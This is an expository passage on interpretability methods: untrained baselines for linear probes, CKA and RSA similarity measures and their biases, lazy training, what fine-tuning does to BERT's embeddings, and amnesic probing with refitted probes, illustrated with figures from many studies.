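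These experiments are more controlled than most, but the comparison with the untrained network has weaknesses. The image networks all started from the same initial weights, so the experiments don't show how much the results would vary with other random weights. According to the supplementary material for *What shapes feature representations?*, the probes on trained networks used images rescaled to a standard range of brightness, while those on untrained networks used the original images, so the rescaling could explain part of the difference between them. NeurIPS's 2020 review of the paper also questions whether the findings would carry over to natural photographs.

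### Bracket type and nesting depth

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that the objective had a much larger effect. The paper is mainly about removing probed directions from a network, but one of its experiments changes only what the network learns to predict. The inputs are strings of two types of brackets, such as ( [ ] ). Some networks learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and others the number of open brackets. For example, "( [" and "[ (" both have two open brackets, but their innermost open brackets are of different types.

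Jiang then probed all the networks for the type of the innermost open bracket. The probes covered only positions where a closing bracket had just made an earlier open bracket the innermost again, and that earlier bracket was at least eight tokens back, so the last token gave no information about the answer. Counting the brackets of each kind still gave the right type 75.5% of the time, so the final comparison used a test set matched on those counts and on the last four tokens. A baseline given both scored exactly 50% on this set.

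The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four seeds, for transformers and for Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention.

| Network | Learned to predict | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Type | 53.0 | 72.8 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Transformer | Depth, two classes | 50.0 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 57.2 |
| Transformer | Exact depth | 49.8 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
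| Mamba | Type | 57.3 | 63.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| Mamba | Depth, two classes | 53.5 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 52.5 |
| Mamba | Exact depth | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |

The main comparison is at the third layer, before the one that feeds the output, where the transformers score 96.1% and 56.0%. The two figures are comparable because the architecture, kind of input, probed property and test positions are the same, and chance is 50% for both. The version with two depth classes also matches the number of possible answers. A nonlinear probe gave 96.9% and 52.5%, so the depth networks were probably not just storing the type in a form that a linear probe can't read. The first figure varied a good deal between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, but the gap is much larger.

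The networks that learned the type had been trained to output it at exactly the positions the probe later used. To test whether this mattered, Jiang trained another group to predict the next valid closing bracket wherever a bracket was open, which amounts to predicting the type at all those positions. Transformers in this group scored 100% at the third layer, so the result doesn't depend on training only at the probed positions.

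One objective trained networks on the probed property itself, so the contrast between objectives is about as strong as it could be. Probing those networks is close to checking their answers to the task. The experiment shows that the objective can determine whether a probe can read a property, but it is little evidence about properties that only help with a task, as tense may help with translation. In the much larger pretrained models Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, the difference disappeared once Jiang compared models with similar task accuracy. Those models had already learned from large amounts of text, and perhaps from code, where the type of a bracket matters.

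### Designing a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to show that learning to translate makes tense easier to read from a network's embeddings. One network could learn to translate English sentences into ordinary French. A second could learn from the same pairs with every French verb changed to its infinitive, so that tense hardly affects the right translation. Both networks should have the same architecture and size, start from the same random weights, and see the sentences in the same order for the same number of steps.

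The loss should also apply at comparable positions. When Jiang trained transformers to predict the next closing bracket at a random 2% of the usual positions, the probe scored 98.3% at the second layer. It scored 72.8% on networks trained on the type only at the positions used for probing, even though they had received far more labels.

Matching task performance is harder. The infinitive version is easier to learn, so equal numbers of steps may leave one network closer to mastering its task. The researcher can probe both networks twice, once at the same level of performance and once after the same number of steps. In Jiang's first test of the larger models, the probe was near chance on Pythia and scored 80.8% on Mamba, but the models differed in task accuracy as well as architecture. At matched accuracy, the probe scored 84.4% on Pythia and 84.9% on Mamba. If two tasks have no common measure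 of performance, as with translation and language modelling, the researcher can at least compare the probe's scores at several checkpoints of each.

A second property helps rule out the possibility that one network is simply better overall. The object's grammatical number would work, because French nouns still show it when the verbs are infinitives. Suppose the probe for tense scores 88% on the ordinary network and 80% on the infinitive one, while the probe for number scores 84% and 82%. The difference is 8 points for tense and 2 for number, which leaves 6 points that a general advantage wouldn't explain. If the researcher repeats this with five seeds and the difference for tense is larger every time, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/32, or about 3%. Probing the shared starting weights also shows whether training on ordinary translation raised the score for tense or training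 on the infinitive version lowered it.

Before training, the researcher should write down the expected result, including the property that each objective should favour and the smallest difference that would count. Jiang did this for three new tasks, predicting how early in the network the answer would become readable, and none of the predictions held for both architectures. The worst prediction was for a task that involved carrying digits in addition. A probe given only the current column of digits already scored 87.6% on this task, so Jiang could have anticipated the problem by running a surface baseline first.

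The threshold in another of these predictions was too low. Jiang sorted four bracket types into two groups and trained networks to name only the group. The prediction was that a probe for the exact type would score at most 30%, where chance is 25%. It scored up to 59.1% on the transformer and 50.6% on Mamba, and Jiang concluded that the networks had kept much of the finer distinction. But a probe that could detect only the group and guessed among its types would score 50%. Mamba's result is therefore not evidence that the finer distinction survived, and the transformer's result is only about 9 points above this baseline. Before setting a threshold, the researcher should work out what the probe could score from the answer to the training task alone.

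## Measuring how far the embeddings themselves moved

A probe shows what happened to one labelled property. To measure how much training changed the embeddings as a whole, researchers run the same inputs through the network before and after training and compare the two sets of embeddings. Most researchers check whether inputs that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. Comparing the embeddings number by number works badly because a network can rotate them or reorder their dimensions, and later layers can compensate.

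The best-known measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be the table of embeddings before training, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, and let Y be the same table after training. Once the average of each column has been subtracted,

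CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every column of Y and every column of X, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

CKA stays the same if you add the same vector to every embedding, multiply all the embeddings by the same number, or rotate or reflect the whole set, but it changes if you stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change gives the same score for almost any two networks with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also tested several measures on ten image networks trained from different random weights. Each layer in one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. This was true for 99.3% of layers when similarity was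 measured with CKA, but for at most 10.6% with canonical correlation analysis, an older method that is unaffected by invertible linear changes.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came to machine learning from neuroscience. As Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) describe it in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, the researcher computes the similarity of every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists of similarities. With cosine similarity, the result doesn't change if all the embeddings are rotated or if any of them changes length, but it can change if the same vector is added to all of them, which doesn't affect CKA. Some researchers replace the cosine with Pearson correlation, which makes RSA sensitive to rotation because it subtracts each embedding's average coordinate, and rotation changes that average.

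### Two features and four inputs

Suppose four inputs differ in two features, u = (1, 1, −1, −1) and v = (1, −1, 1, −1). Before training, the two columns of the embedding table are u and v, and after training they are 3u and v. The dot product of u with itself is 4, as is that of v with itself, and the dot product of u with v is 0. This gives

CKA = (12² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) · √(36² + 4²)) = 160 / 204.9 ≈ 0.78

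A linear probe reads both features perfectly each time, since the sign of the first number gives u and the sign of the second gives v. The gain is therefore zero, even though the embeddings moved. RSA with cosine similarity gives 0.59 for the same change, so scores from the two measures can't be compared with each other.

Rotating the original embeddings by 45 degrees changes every coordinate, moving the first input from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), but CKA stays at 1. A new probe still recovers both features perfectly. The old probe for u, which used only the first number, now gets zero for two of the four inputs and can't classify them. A CKA of 1 therefore doesn't mean a probe can be reused without refitting.

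CKA can also stay high when further training erases a feature. If training turns the columns 3u and v into 3u and 0, a probe for v falls from 100% to 50% accuracy, but CKA between the two sets of embeddings is 0.99. This is because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and v accounted for only a tenth of the variance.

Movement and gain are therefore separate findings, and a study should report both. They differ because a linear probe can undo any invertible linear change by adjusting its weights, while CKA detects most such changes. The probe can't adjust its weights as freely when it has few labelled examples or a penalty on large weights. Tripling u might then make u easier to learn and produce a small gain.

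### Why unrelated embeddings can look alike

CKA can be high for embeddings that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for two unrelated tables of random numbers. If both have N rows and P columns, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

For 1,000 inputs and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this is 0.80, which is higher than the value in the worked example, even though the embeddings there were closely related. For 100,000 inputs it is 0.04. Real embeddings usually vary mainly in fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but it can still make a wide network look more stable than a narrow one.

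The inflation arises because the calculation compares each input with itself as well as with the others. An embedding's dot product with itself is always large and positive, which makes the two networks look similar. Debiased CKA corrects for these self-comparisons and averages about zero for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on image networks and recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. With magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, standard CKA was equally high whether or not the recordings were matched with the right pictures, while debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. In their work on averaging generated tokens, Wang and colleagues found that standard CKA rose when they added noise to the embeddings or shuffled the pairs.

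Debiasing reduces the problem without removing it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend a related distance for small samples, and its square does have an unbiased estimator. If S(X, Y) is the average product of the two networks' centred similarities over pairs of inputs, then

CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y)

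This distance is not normalised, so a uniform change of scale also affects it. In the theory, the neurons are a random sample from each system. That assumption fits brain recordings better than a comparison of one network before and after training, where the researcher has data from every neuron and each neuron in one set corresponds to a neuron in the other.

A few unusual inputs can also distort CKA. Murphy and colleagues cite Davari and others, who raised or lowered the score almost at will by moving a subset of the embeddings, without changing how the network behaved.

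A more general remedy is to measure the similarity score that unrelated embeddings would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the inputs in one network many times and recompute the similarity each time. They set the calibrated score to zero if the real score doesn't exceed a high percentile of the shuffled ones, and they calculate a p-value as in the Monte Carlo test with untrained networks. When they applied this method to the claim that language and vision models grow more alike as they get larger, most of the trend disappeared for measures such as CKA.

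Agreement on which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. For unrelated embeddings of any width, two lists of k neighbours among n inputs have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why online reinforcement learning makes models forget less, defines a compromise that calculates CKA only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks.

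Gröger and colleagues also correct for searching over layers. If a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of another and reports the highest score, deeper networks tend to score higher by chance. A researcher studying one network before and after training can avoid this by comparing each layer only with itself.

Shuffling tests whether two sets of embeddings are related at all, and they almost always are when both networks received the same inputs. To judge whether training moved the embeddings far, the researcher also needs to know how similar two untrained networks are to each other, and two trained ones. Suppose debiased CKA is 0.60 between a trained network and its own starting point, 0.55 between two random starting points, and 0.90 between two networks trained from different seeds. Then the trained network resembles its own starting point hardly more than it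 resembles any other random network, and training has given networks with different seeds similar embeddings.

Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ten on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The early layers of the two groups were similar to each other and much less similar to those of untrained networks. This is good evidence that training changed these layers systematically, but it doesn't show which properties became easier to read from them.

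### Learning with hidden layers that barely move

A network can learn its task while its hidden layers stay almost where they started. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. If w₀ is the starting weights and h(w) the network's output, a lazy network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting point,

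h̄(w) = h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀)

where Dh(w₀) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights.

Chizat and colleagues show that this depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying the output by a large number α means the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in it, so the network's response to its weights hardly changes. Width can have the same effect. A network with one hidden layer of m units becomes lazy as m grows if the sum of the units' contributions is multiplied by 1/√m, but if the sum is multiplied by 1/m instead, the hidden layer keeps moving at any width.

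For example, suppose 10,000 hidden units have activations of about 1, and the output adds or subtracts each activation and divides the total by 100. If every unit shifts by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. That could change the network's answer, even though each unit moved by only 1%. CKA between the hidden layer before and after the shift would be very close to 1.

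A probe of such a layer mostly measures what the architecture and the random starting weights preserve. For most properties, it will score almost the same as before training, even if the network has mastered its task. The exceptions are the task's answer and anything that can be inferred from it, because the small shifts all line up with the output weights, and a probe with similar weights can detect them. A lazy network can therefore pass the task-answer check at its last hidden layer but show no gain for tense or word order, so the lack of a gain doesn't mean that training failed.

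*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) shows that a lazy network may not encode the comparison it is trained to make. The task is to decide whether two symbols are the same or different. When the hidden layer could change freely, its weights came to encode this comparison. A lazy network could still succeed by relying on statistical differences between "same" and "different" examples, but it needed much more training data.

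In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained the same image network with different degrees of laziness. Test accuracy rose in both lazy and non-lazy training, so it is a poor guide to whether the hidden layers learned anything. They propose measuring the smallest number of dimensions needed to keep the classes apart. This measure tracked the degree of laziness well, and it is closer to a probe than CKA is because it uses the task's labels.

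Large networks in practical use are probably not fully lazy. Chizat and colleagues found that making convolutional image networks lazier made them perform worse, sometimes no better than older linear methods. But laziness is a matter of degree, and one layer may move very little even if others move a lot.

### Trained and random speech models

RSA can also compare embeddings with a description of the inputs, so it can serve as an alternative to a probe. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) used it this way in *Analyzing analytical methods* to study whether speech networks encode phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. They examined a transformer and a recurrent network trained to transcribe speech, and a second recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with pictures. They ran the same analyses on a version of each network with random weights.

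For whole utterances, they measured how similar two phoneme sequences are by

1 − (number of edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

So "cat" and "cats", with three and four phonemes, have a similarity of 0.75. They then tested whether utterances with similar phonemes also had similar embeddings. They also trained linear probes to detect which phonemes an utterance contained. Both methods clearly separated the trained networks from the random ones.

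The results were different for single moments of speech, each lasting a few milliseconds. A linear probe identified the current phoneme almost as well from recurrent networks with random weights as from trained ones, and RSA gave low correlations for both. Chrupała and colleagues point out that if they had used only the probe on single moments, the most common method in this field, they would have concluded that learning only weakly affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

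Chrupała and colleagues attribute the strong random scores to recurrence, which passes on earlier inputs even with random weights. In the random transformer, each position mixes in the whole utterance from the first layer on, and the probe did not improve with depth. Averaging over the utterance lowered the random recurrent networks' scores because their activations largely cancelled out. This may explain part of the clearer separation between trained and random networks for whole utterances. They recommend always running the random version and using more than one method.

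### What fine-tuning does to BERT

In fine-tuning, the "before" network is already pretrained, so comparing it with the fine-tuned network measures what the extra training changed. If the fine-tuned network were compared with a random one instead, the difference would also include the effects of pretraining.

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on three tasks: inference between sentences, answering questions about a passage, and parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). They used RSA on the embeddings of 5,000 tokens to compare each layer with the same layer of the original model, and averaged the results over three separately pretrained models. On sentences from Wikipedia, most of the change was in the top layers. After training on inference, the similarity at the second-to-last layer was still 0.84. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up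 to layer 7, and the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The embeddings moved further on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia, so the measured movement depends on the choice of inputs.

RSA can't show whether these movements matter to the task, so Merchant and colleagues also kept some layers fixed during fine-tuning. On the inference task, accuracy hardly fell as long as the last two layers could change. Question answering needed more than three layers that could change, and parsing needed more still, which matches the order from RSA.

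Their probe scores changed much less than the embeddings did. The table gives a nonlinear probe's F1 score on the original model, then how many points the scores for a random BERT and the three fine-tuned ones differ from it. F1 balances wrong labels against missed ones.

| Property | Original BERT | Random | Inference | Questions | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
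| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Role in the event | 92.87 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Relation between two nouns | 79.50 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves most linguistic information in place, and the comparison with random BERT supports this. They also describe the changes as similar in size to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points. Many of the changes are that small, but the gain for phrase types after training on parsing was 4.35 points, about six times as large. One would expect a gain there, since parsing depends on how words group into phrases.

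In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied how embeddings with different labels move relative to each other. They sorted the embeddings into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label, then measured the distance between two clusters as the width of the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between them. In the last layer of BERT, fine-tuning on a task increased each label's distance to the nearest other label, even though a linear classifier could already separate the labels in the data perfectly.

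Fine-tuning on a task other than the probed one could move the embeddings of different labels farther apart or closer together. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT on several tasks and then probed each version for the function of prepositions, a task with 40 labels.

| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from their nearest neighbour | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.75 |
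| Preposition function | 40 of 40 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role | 27 of 40 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 of 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

The last row makes sense because part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training drew together words that the probe had to tell apart. Accuracy and distance change in the same direction in all three cases, but three is a small number. The distances also aren't adjusted for the overall size of the embeddings, so they could grow if fine-tuning just made all the embeddings larger.

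Fine-tuning can reorganise embeddings a lot while improving a probe's accuracy only a little. In the smallest BERT, which has two layers, the method needed 3,936 clusters to separate the parts of speech before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, but a nonlinear probe's accuracy rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%. The probe could already separate the scattered clusters, so the simpler arrangement helped it little. A linear probe might have gained more. In a four-layer model, fine-tuning on preposition function lowered the probe's accuracy on that same task from 86.26% to 85.08%.

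A gain in probe accuracy can also come from information moving to the position that the researcher probes. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three models and used a linear probe to detect sentences with two adjacent words swapped. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the probe's accuracy on the vector of the special first token, which the model uses to classify the sentence, rose by 5.35 points on average over the upper six layers. Its accuracy on the average of all token vectors rose by only 1.74 points.

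Before fine-tuning, probes already performed better on the model's averaged embeddings than on its first token. Fine-tuning did not improve the first-token probes enough to significantly outperform those original averaged-embedding probes. Mosbach and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the first token's attention spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers. Fine-tuning had apparently caused the first token to collect information that was already available at other positions. A researcher who probed only the first token might have concluded that the model had learned more about word order.

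Training RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of film reviews had the opposite effect, lowering the probe's score by 7.22 points on the first token and 4.87 on the average. Because the score on the average also fell, information moving between positions is unlikely to explain all of the loss. The model also became worse at predicting hidden words, and restoring the original last layers largely undid the damage. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that word order may still have been present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

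### Base models and their post-trained versions

How far a model's embeddings move during further training depends on the task and on how many weights can change. *SliceFine* (2025), which fine-tunes small slices of a pretrained network, reports CKA with the original model for slices of different sizes. On two paraphrase-recognition tasks, CKA stayed high in the final layer even with larger slices, a result the paper compares to lazy training. On sentiment and grammatical acceptability, CKA fell as the slices grew, especially in the upper layers.

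Larger movements can be harmful. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied how lazy networks were while they learned a series of tasks. Above a certain level of laziness, the networks' embeddings of earlier data hardly changed, but in less lazy networks they changed more, and those networks forgot more of what they had learned. A base model whose embeddings move a lot in post-training may therefore also lose properties that the probes don't test for.

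In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) compared probe scores at successive stages. They gave language models a question and five retrieved documents, which contained the answer, lacked it or contained two conflicting answers. They used a linear probe at the last token of the prompt to classify which of the three cases applied. Chance accuracy is 33%, and a classifier based on word counts scored 35.6%.

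For OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the probe scored 75% on the base model, 77% after training on example responses, 77% after training on people's preferences and 78% on the final version. When prompted to answer only if the documents allowed it, the same models showed almost no sign of distinguishing the three cases, with accuracies between 27% and 36% at every stage. Post-training therefore added about 3 points to a score that was already 42 points above chance, and the model still did not act on the information. With 1,435 test items, each score has a standard error of just over one point, so the 3-point gain is uncertain.

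The four scores may not come from the same kind of vector either. For each model, Huq and colleagues chose the layer and vector that did best on validation data. In the base model, the output of one component within a layer did slightly better than the layer's full embedding, while in the later versions the full embedding did better. The gain for the full embedding alone is therefore probably a little larger than the gain in the published scores.

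These scores also don't show that pretraining produced the other 42 points, because the experiment had no untrained network. Word counts alone are clearly not enough to explain them. But the researchers made each conflicting case by including two nearly identical copies of a document with different answers, and random attention layers might preserve some trace of that repetition. Running the same prompts through a copy of OLMo-2 with random weights would test this.

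The second and third stages have identical results, to two decimal places, on all nine measures that Huq and colleagues report for each model. Preference training may have changed very little, or the researchers may have accidentally tested the same weights twice. Comparing the two sets of embeddings number by number would show which happened, because identical weights would give identical embeddings, apart from rounding.

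## What a passed or failed check allows one to conclude

The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on how a probe's scores compare between trained and untrained networks, and between networks trained on different objectives. The table lists the possible outcomes, assuming that the embeddings contain the answer to the network's own task and that the two members of a minimal pair have clearly different embeddings.

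| Probe's scores | Strongest claim | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained above untrained, but only with objectives that depend on the property | Training on this objective made the property easier to read | Remove or alter the information and see whether the network's output changes |
| Trained above untrained with every objective | Training made the property easier to read, but not because of one particular objective | Train on random targets, or on data in which the property can't help |
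| Equal, and both above chance | The property is readable, and the test found no gain from training | Use a more sensitive measure and work out how large a gain the data rule out |
| Trained below untrained | Training made the property harder for this probe to read | Try a nonlinear probe, other layers and earlier checkpoints |
| Neither above chance | This probe can't read the property from these embeddings | Plant a signal of known strength, then try other probes and positions |

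All of these claims are about what a probe can read, so even the strongest leaves open whether the network uses the property.

Probe accuracy may rise under every training objective because all the objectives depend on the probed property. For example, translation and language modelling both depend on tense, so both could make it easier to read from the embeddings. Training on random targets helps to show how much of the gain any training would produce, as it did for tense in BERT.

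Similar probe scores before and after training don't show that training had no effect. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network trained to build promising drug molecules. Linear probes on the embeddings of 32,054 molecules scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. The two networks' scores differed by no more than 0.036 on any property, and the untrained network scored slightly higher on molecular size and weight. Yet training had worked, since only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that these probes are "insensitive to what training accomplished". A molecule's weight follows almost directly from the atoms in the input, so it would be more informative to probe for something the network has to learn, such as how promising a half-built molecule is.

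A lower probe score after training doesn't show that the network has lost the information. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes image classifiers trained on data with some corrupted labels. When few labels were corrupted, probes did better on the trained networks than on untrained ones. When 80% were corrupted, one kind of probe did better on the untrained network in three combinations of architecture and data set. The researchers had built that probe from corrupted labels too, so it may have scored lower on the trained network because the network had memorised those labels.

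When a probe does no better than chance on either the trained or the untrained network, the property may still be present in a form the probe can't use. For example, linear regression failed to read digits from any layer of Gemma, although logistic regression succeeded. *Representation in large language models* treats one probe's failure as poor evidence that information is absent, and the failure of many different probes as strong but not conclusive evidence.

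### Objections to the untrained baseline

A random network may compute something useful, as the random PointNet did with the magnesium decays. Subtracting the untrained network's score might then seem to discount a real computation in the trained network.

The gain in a probe's score from before to after training measures only what training added. If the network already computed the property with its starting weights, the trained network may still compute it, but it didn't learn to. Probing the raw input too shows whether the random layers contributed anything. Random layers made parts of speech easier to read in ELMo, but made the coordinates of places harder to read in Pythia.

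A researcher could also test whether training preserved the random network's computation by fitting a probe on the step-0 network and applying it, without refitting, to the trained one. If the probe still works, the original encoding probably survived. If it fails but a new probe fitted on the trained network scores as well as the first did at step 0, training changed the encoding without making the property any easier to read, and comparing only those two scores would miss the change.

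People who only want to detect something object that the source of a probe's signal doesn't matter to them. A company that uses a probe to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, needs the probe to catch those requests, whether the signal comes from training or from their wording. This seems right, and such a company can skip the untrained network if it makes no claim about learning, but it still needs something to compare the probe with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point against the view that only usefulness matters, since a benchmark with no baseline and no estimate of uncertainty can also produce false discoveries.

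For detection, the natural comparison is with the best alternative that takes little compute. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) shows that this comparison can give a different impression from one with random weights. On a data set of mouse behaviour, an encoder called hBehaveMAE beat the same encoder with random weights by 16.2 points with a linear classifier. On the same data, another trained encoder, BAMS, scored 23.8 points below a generic recipe that needs no training, though the two were level with a classifier that combines information over time. Knowing that training improved an encoder is therefore not enough for a developer to decide whether it is worth using.

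The untrained score can still help identify a fragile detector. If the probe does as well on random layers as on trained ones, it may be relying on particular words, and someone could evade it by choosing others. Tests on reworded requests would show whether this is a problem in practice.

The most serious objection is that a network may use information that was already in its input. A translation model can get tense from its token embeddings and pass it through every layer without making it easier for a probe to read. The gain would then be zero even if every translation depended on tense.

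In the experiment on parts of speech in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some BERT layers did not significantly beat random networks. The paper warns against concluding that these layers lack part-of-speech information. A failed check therefore counts against the claim that training made the property easier to read, but it does not show whether the model uses the property. To test that, researchers have to intervene in the network.

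### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could then predict words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by fitting a linear probe and removing the directions it relies on. It then fits a new probe to what is left and repeats the process until the probe does hardly better than always guessing the most frequent label. If w is a direction of length one, removing it means replacing each embedding h with

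h′ = h − (h · w) w

which sets the part of h along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Removing many directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Each BERT embedding has 768 numbers. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, at naming a word it could see. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 94%.

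| Property | Probe | Most frequent label | Directions removed | Words, property removed | Words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
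| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for 12 parts of speech is the most convincing. Removing this information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4 to 5. When the researchers supplied the correct tags again and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so knowing the part of speech was enough to make up for the loss. The result for grammatical links is much weaker evidence, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model.

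The probe could easily detect phrase boundaries, but removing them did not hurt the model's performance. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the property's importance was only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to establish much.

BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so the results with the word hidden are more relevant to its training. In that setting, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Removing part-of-speech information affected grammatical words most. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little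 after all.

These results support the objection about information in the input. In the experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, BERT's last layer did not significantly beat random networks on parts of speech, but removing part-of-speech information from that layer made BERT much worse at predicting words. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different texts and the random-network test had only 500 sentences. Still, it suggests that a layer can contain information that the network uses even when the test shows no significant gain from training.

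Iterative nullspace projection can also remove information that only accompanies the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions this method chose. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, that would be no evidence that the model uses the property. The problem did not occur with mean projection or LEACE, which remove a property more precisely.

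### Why the probe has to be refitted

Jiang shows that removing only the single direction that a probe found does not establish whether a network needed the property, because the property is usually still readable afterward. On a transformer that tracks nesting depth in brackets, a new probe scored 1.000 both before and after the removal. On a Mamba network that tracks whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, the score went from 0.987 to 0.988. Many studies nevertheless rely on this kind of removal to conclude that the network needed the property if its accuracy falls, or did not need it if accuracy holds up.

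Jiang explains this with an embedding that contains the same label twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. If the rest of the network uses the first number, its accuracy collapses even though y is still available. If it uses the second number, its accuracy doesn't change, even though the network depends on y completely.

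Refitting the probe after the removal reveals the problem and takes little work. Jiang therefore kept removing directions until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. The experiment covered five architectures on each of three tasks: bracket depth, odd and even numbers, and tracking successive rearrangements of three objects. On the last two tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing many directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten task-architecture combinations, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by no more than 3.9%.

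Even these removals were often incomplete. In seven of these ten combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Removal can also take out too much. For bracket depth, 100 directions were most of the 128 available, and removing random ones reduced performance by up to 64%. Jiang therefore used 32 directions for that comparison. Removing the 32 chosen by the probes reduced the transformer's performance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

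In one run, Jiang removed 23 directions from the last layer of a Mamba network, which is followed only by the output step. A new probe then scored 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the network still did its task perfectly well. One possible explanation is that the information survived in a form that linear probes can't detect. If so, a property may still be present even when a refitted probe scores at chance.

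The probe and the intervention must also act on the same vector. Software for some Mamba networks returns a layer's output separately from the running total that the layer adds it to, so a researcher could easily probe one and alter the other without noticing.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about the puzzles, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones. This shows that the networks do not especially depend on those directions. It would be evidence that the networks can do without the facts themselves only if new probes, fitted after the removal, could no longer read them.

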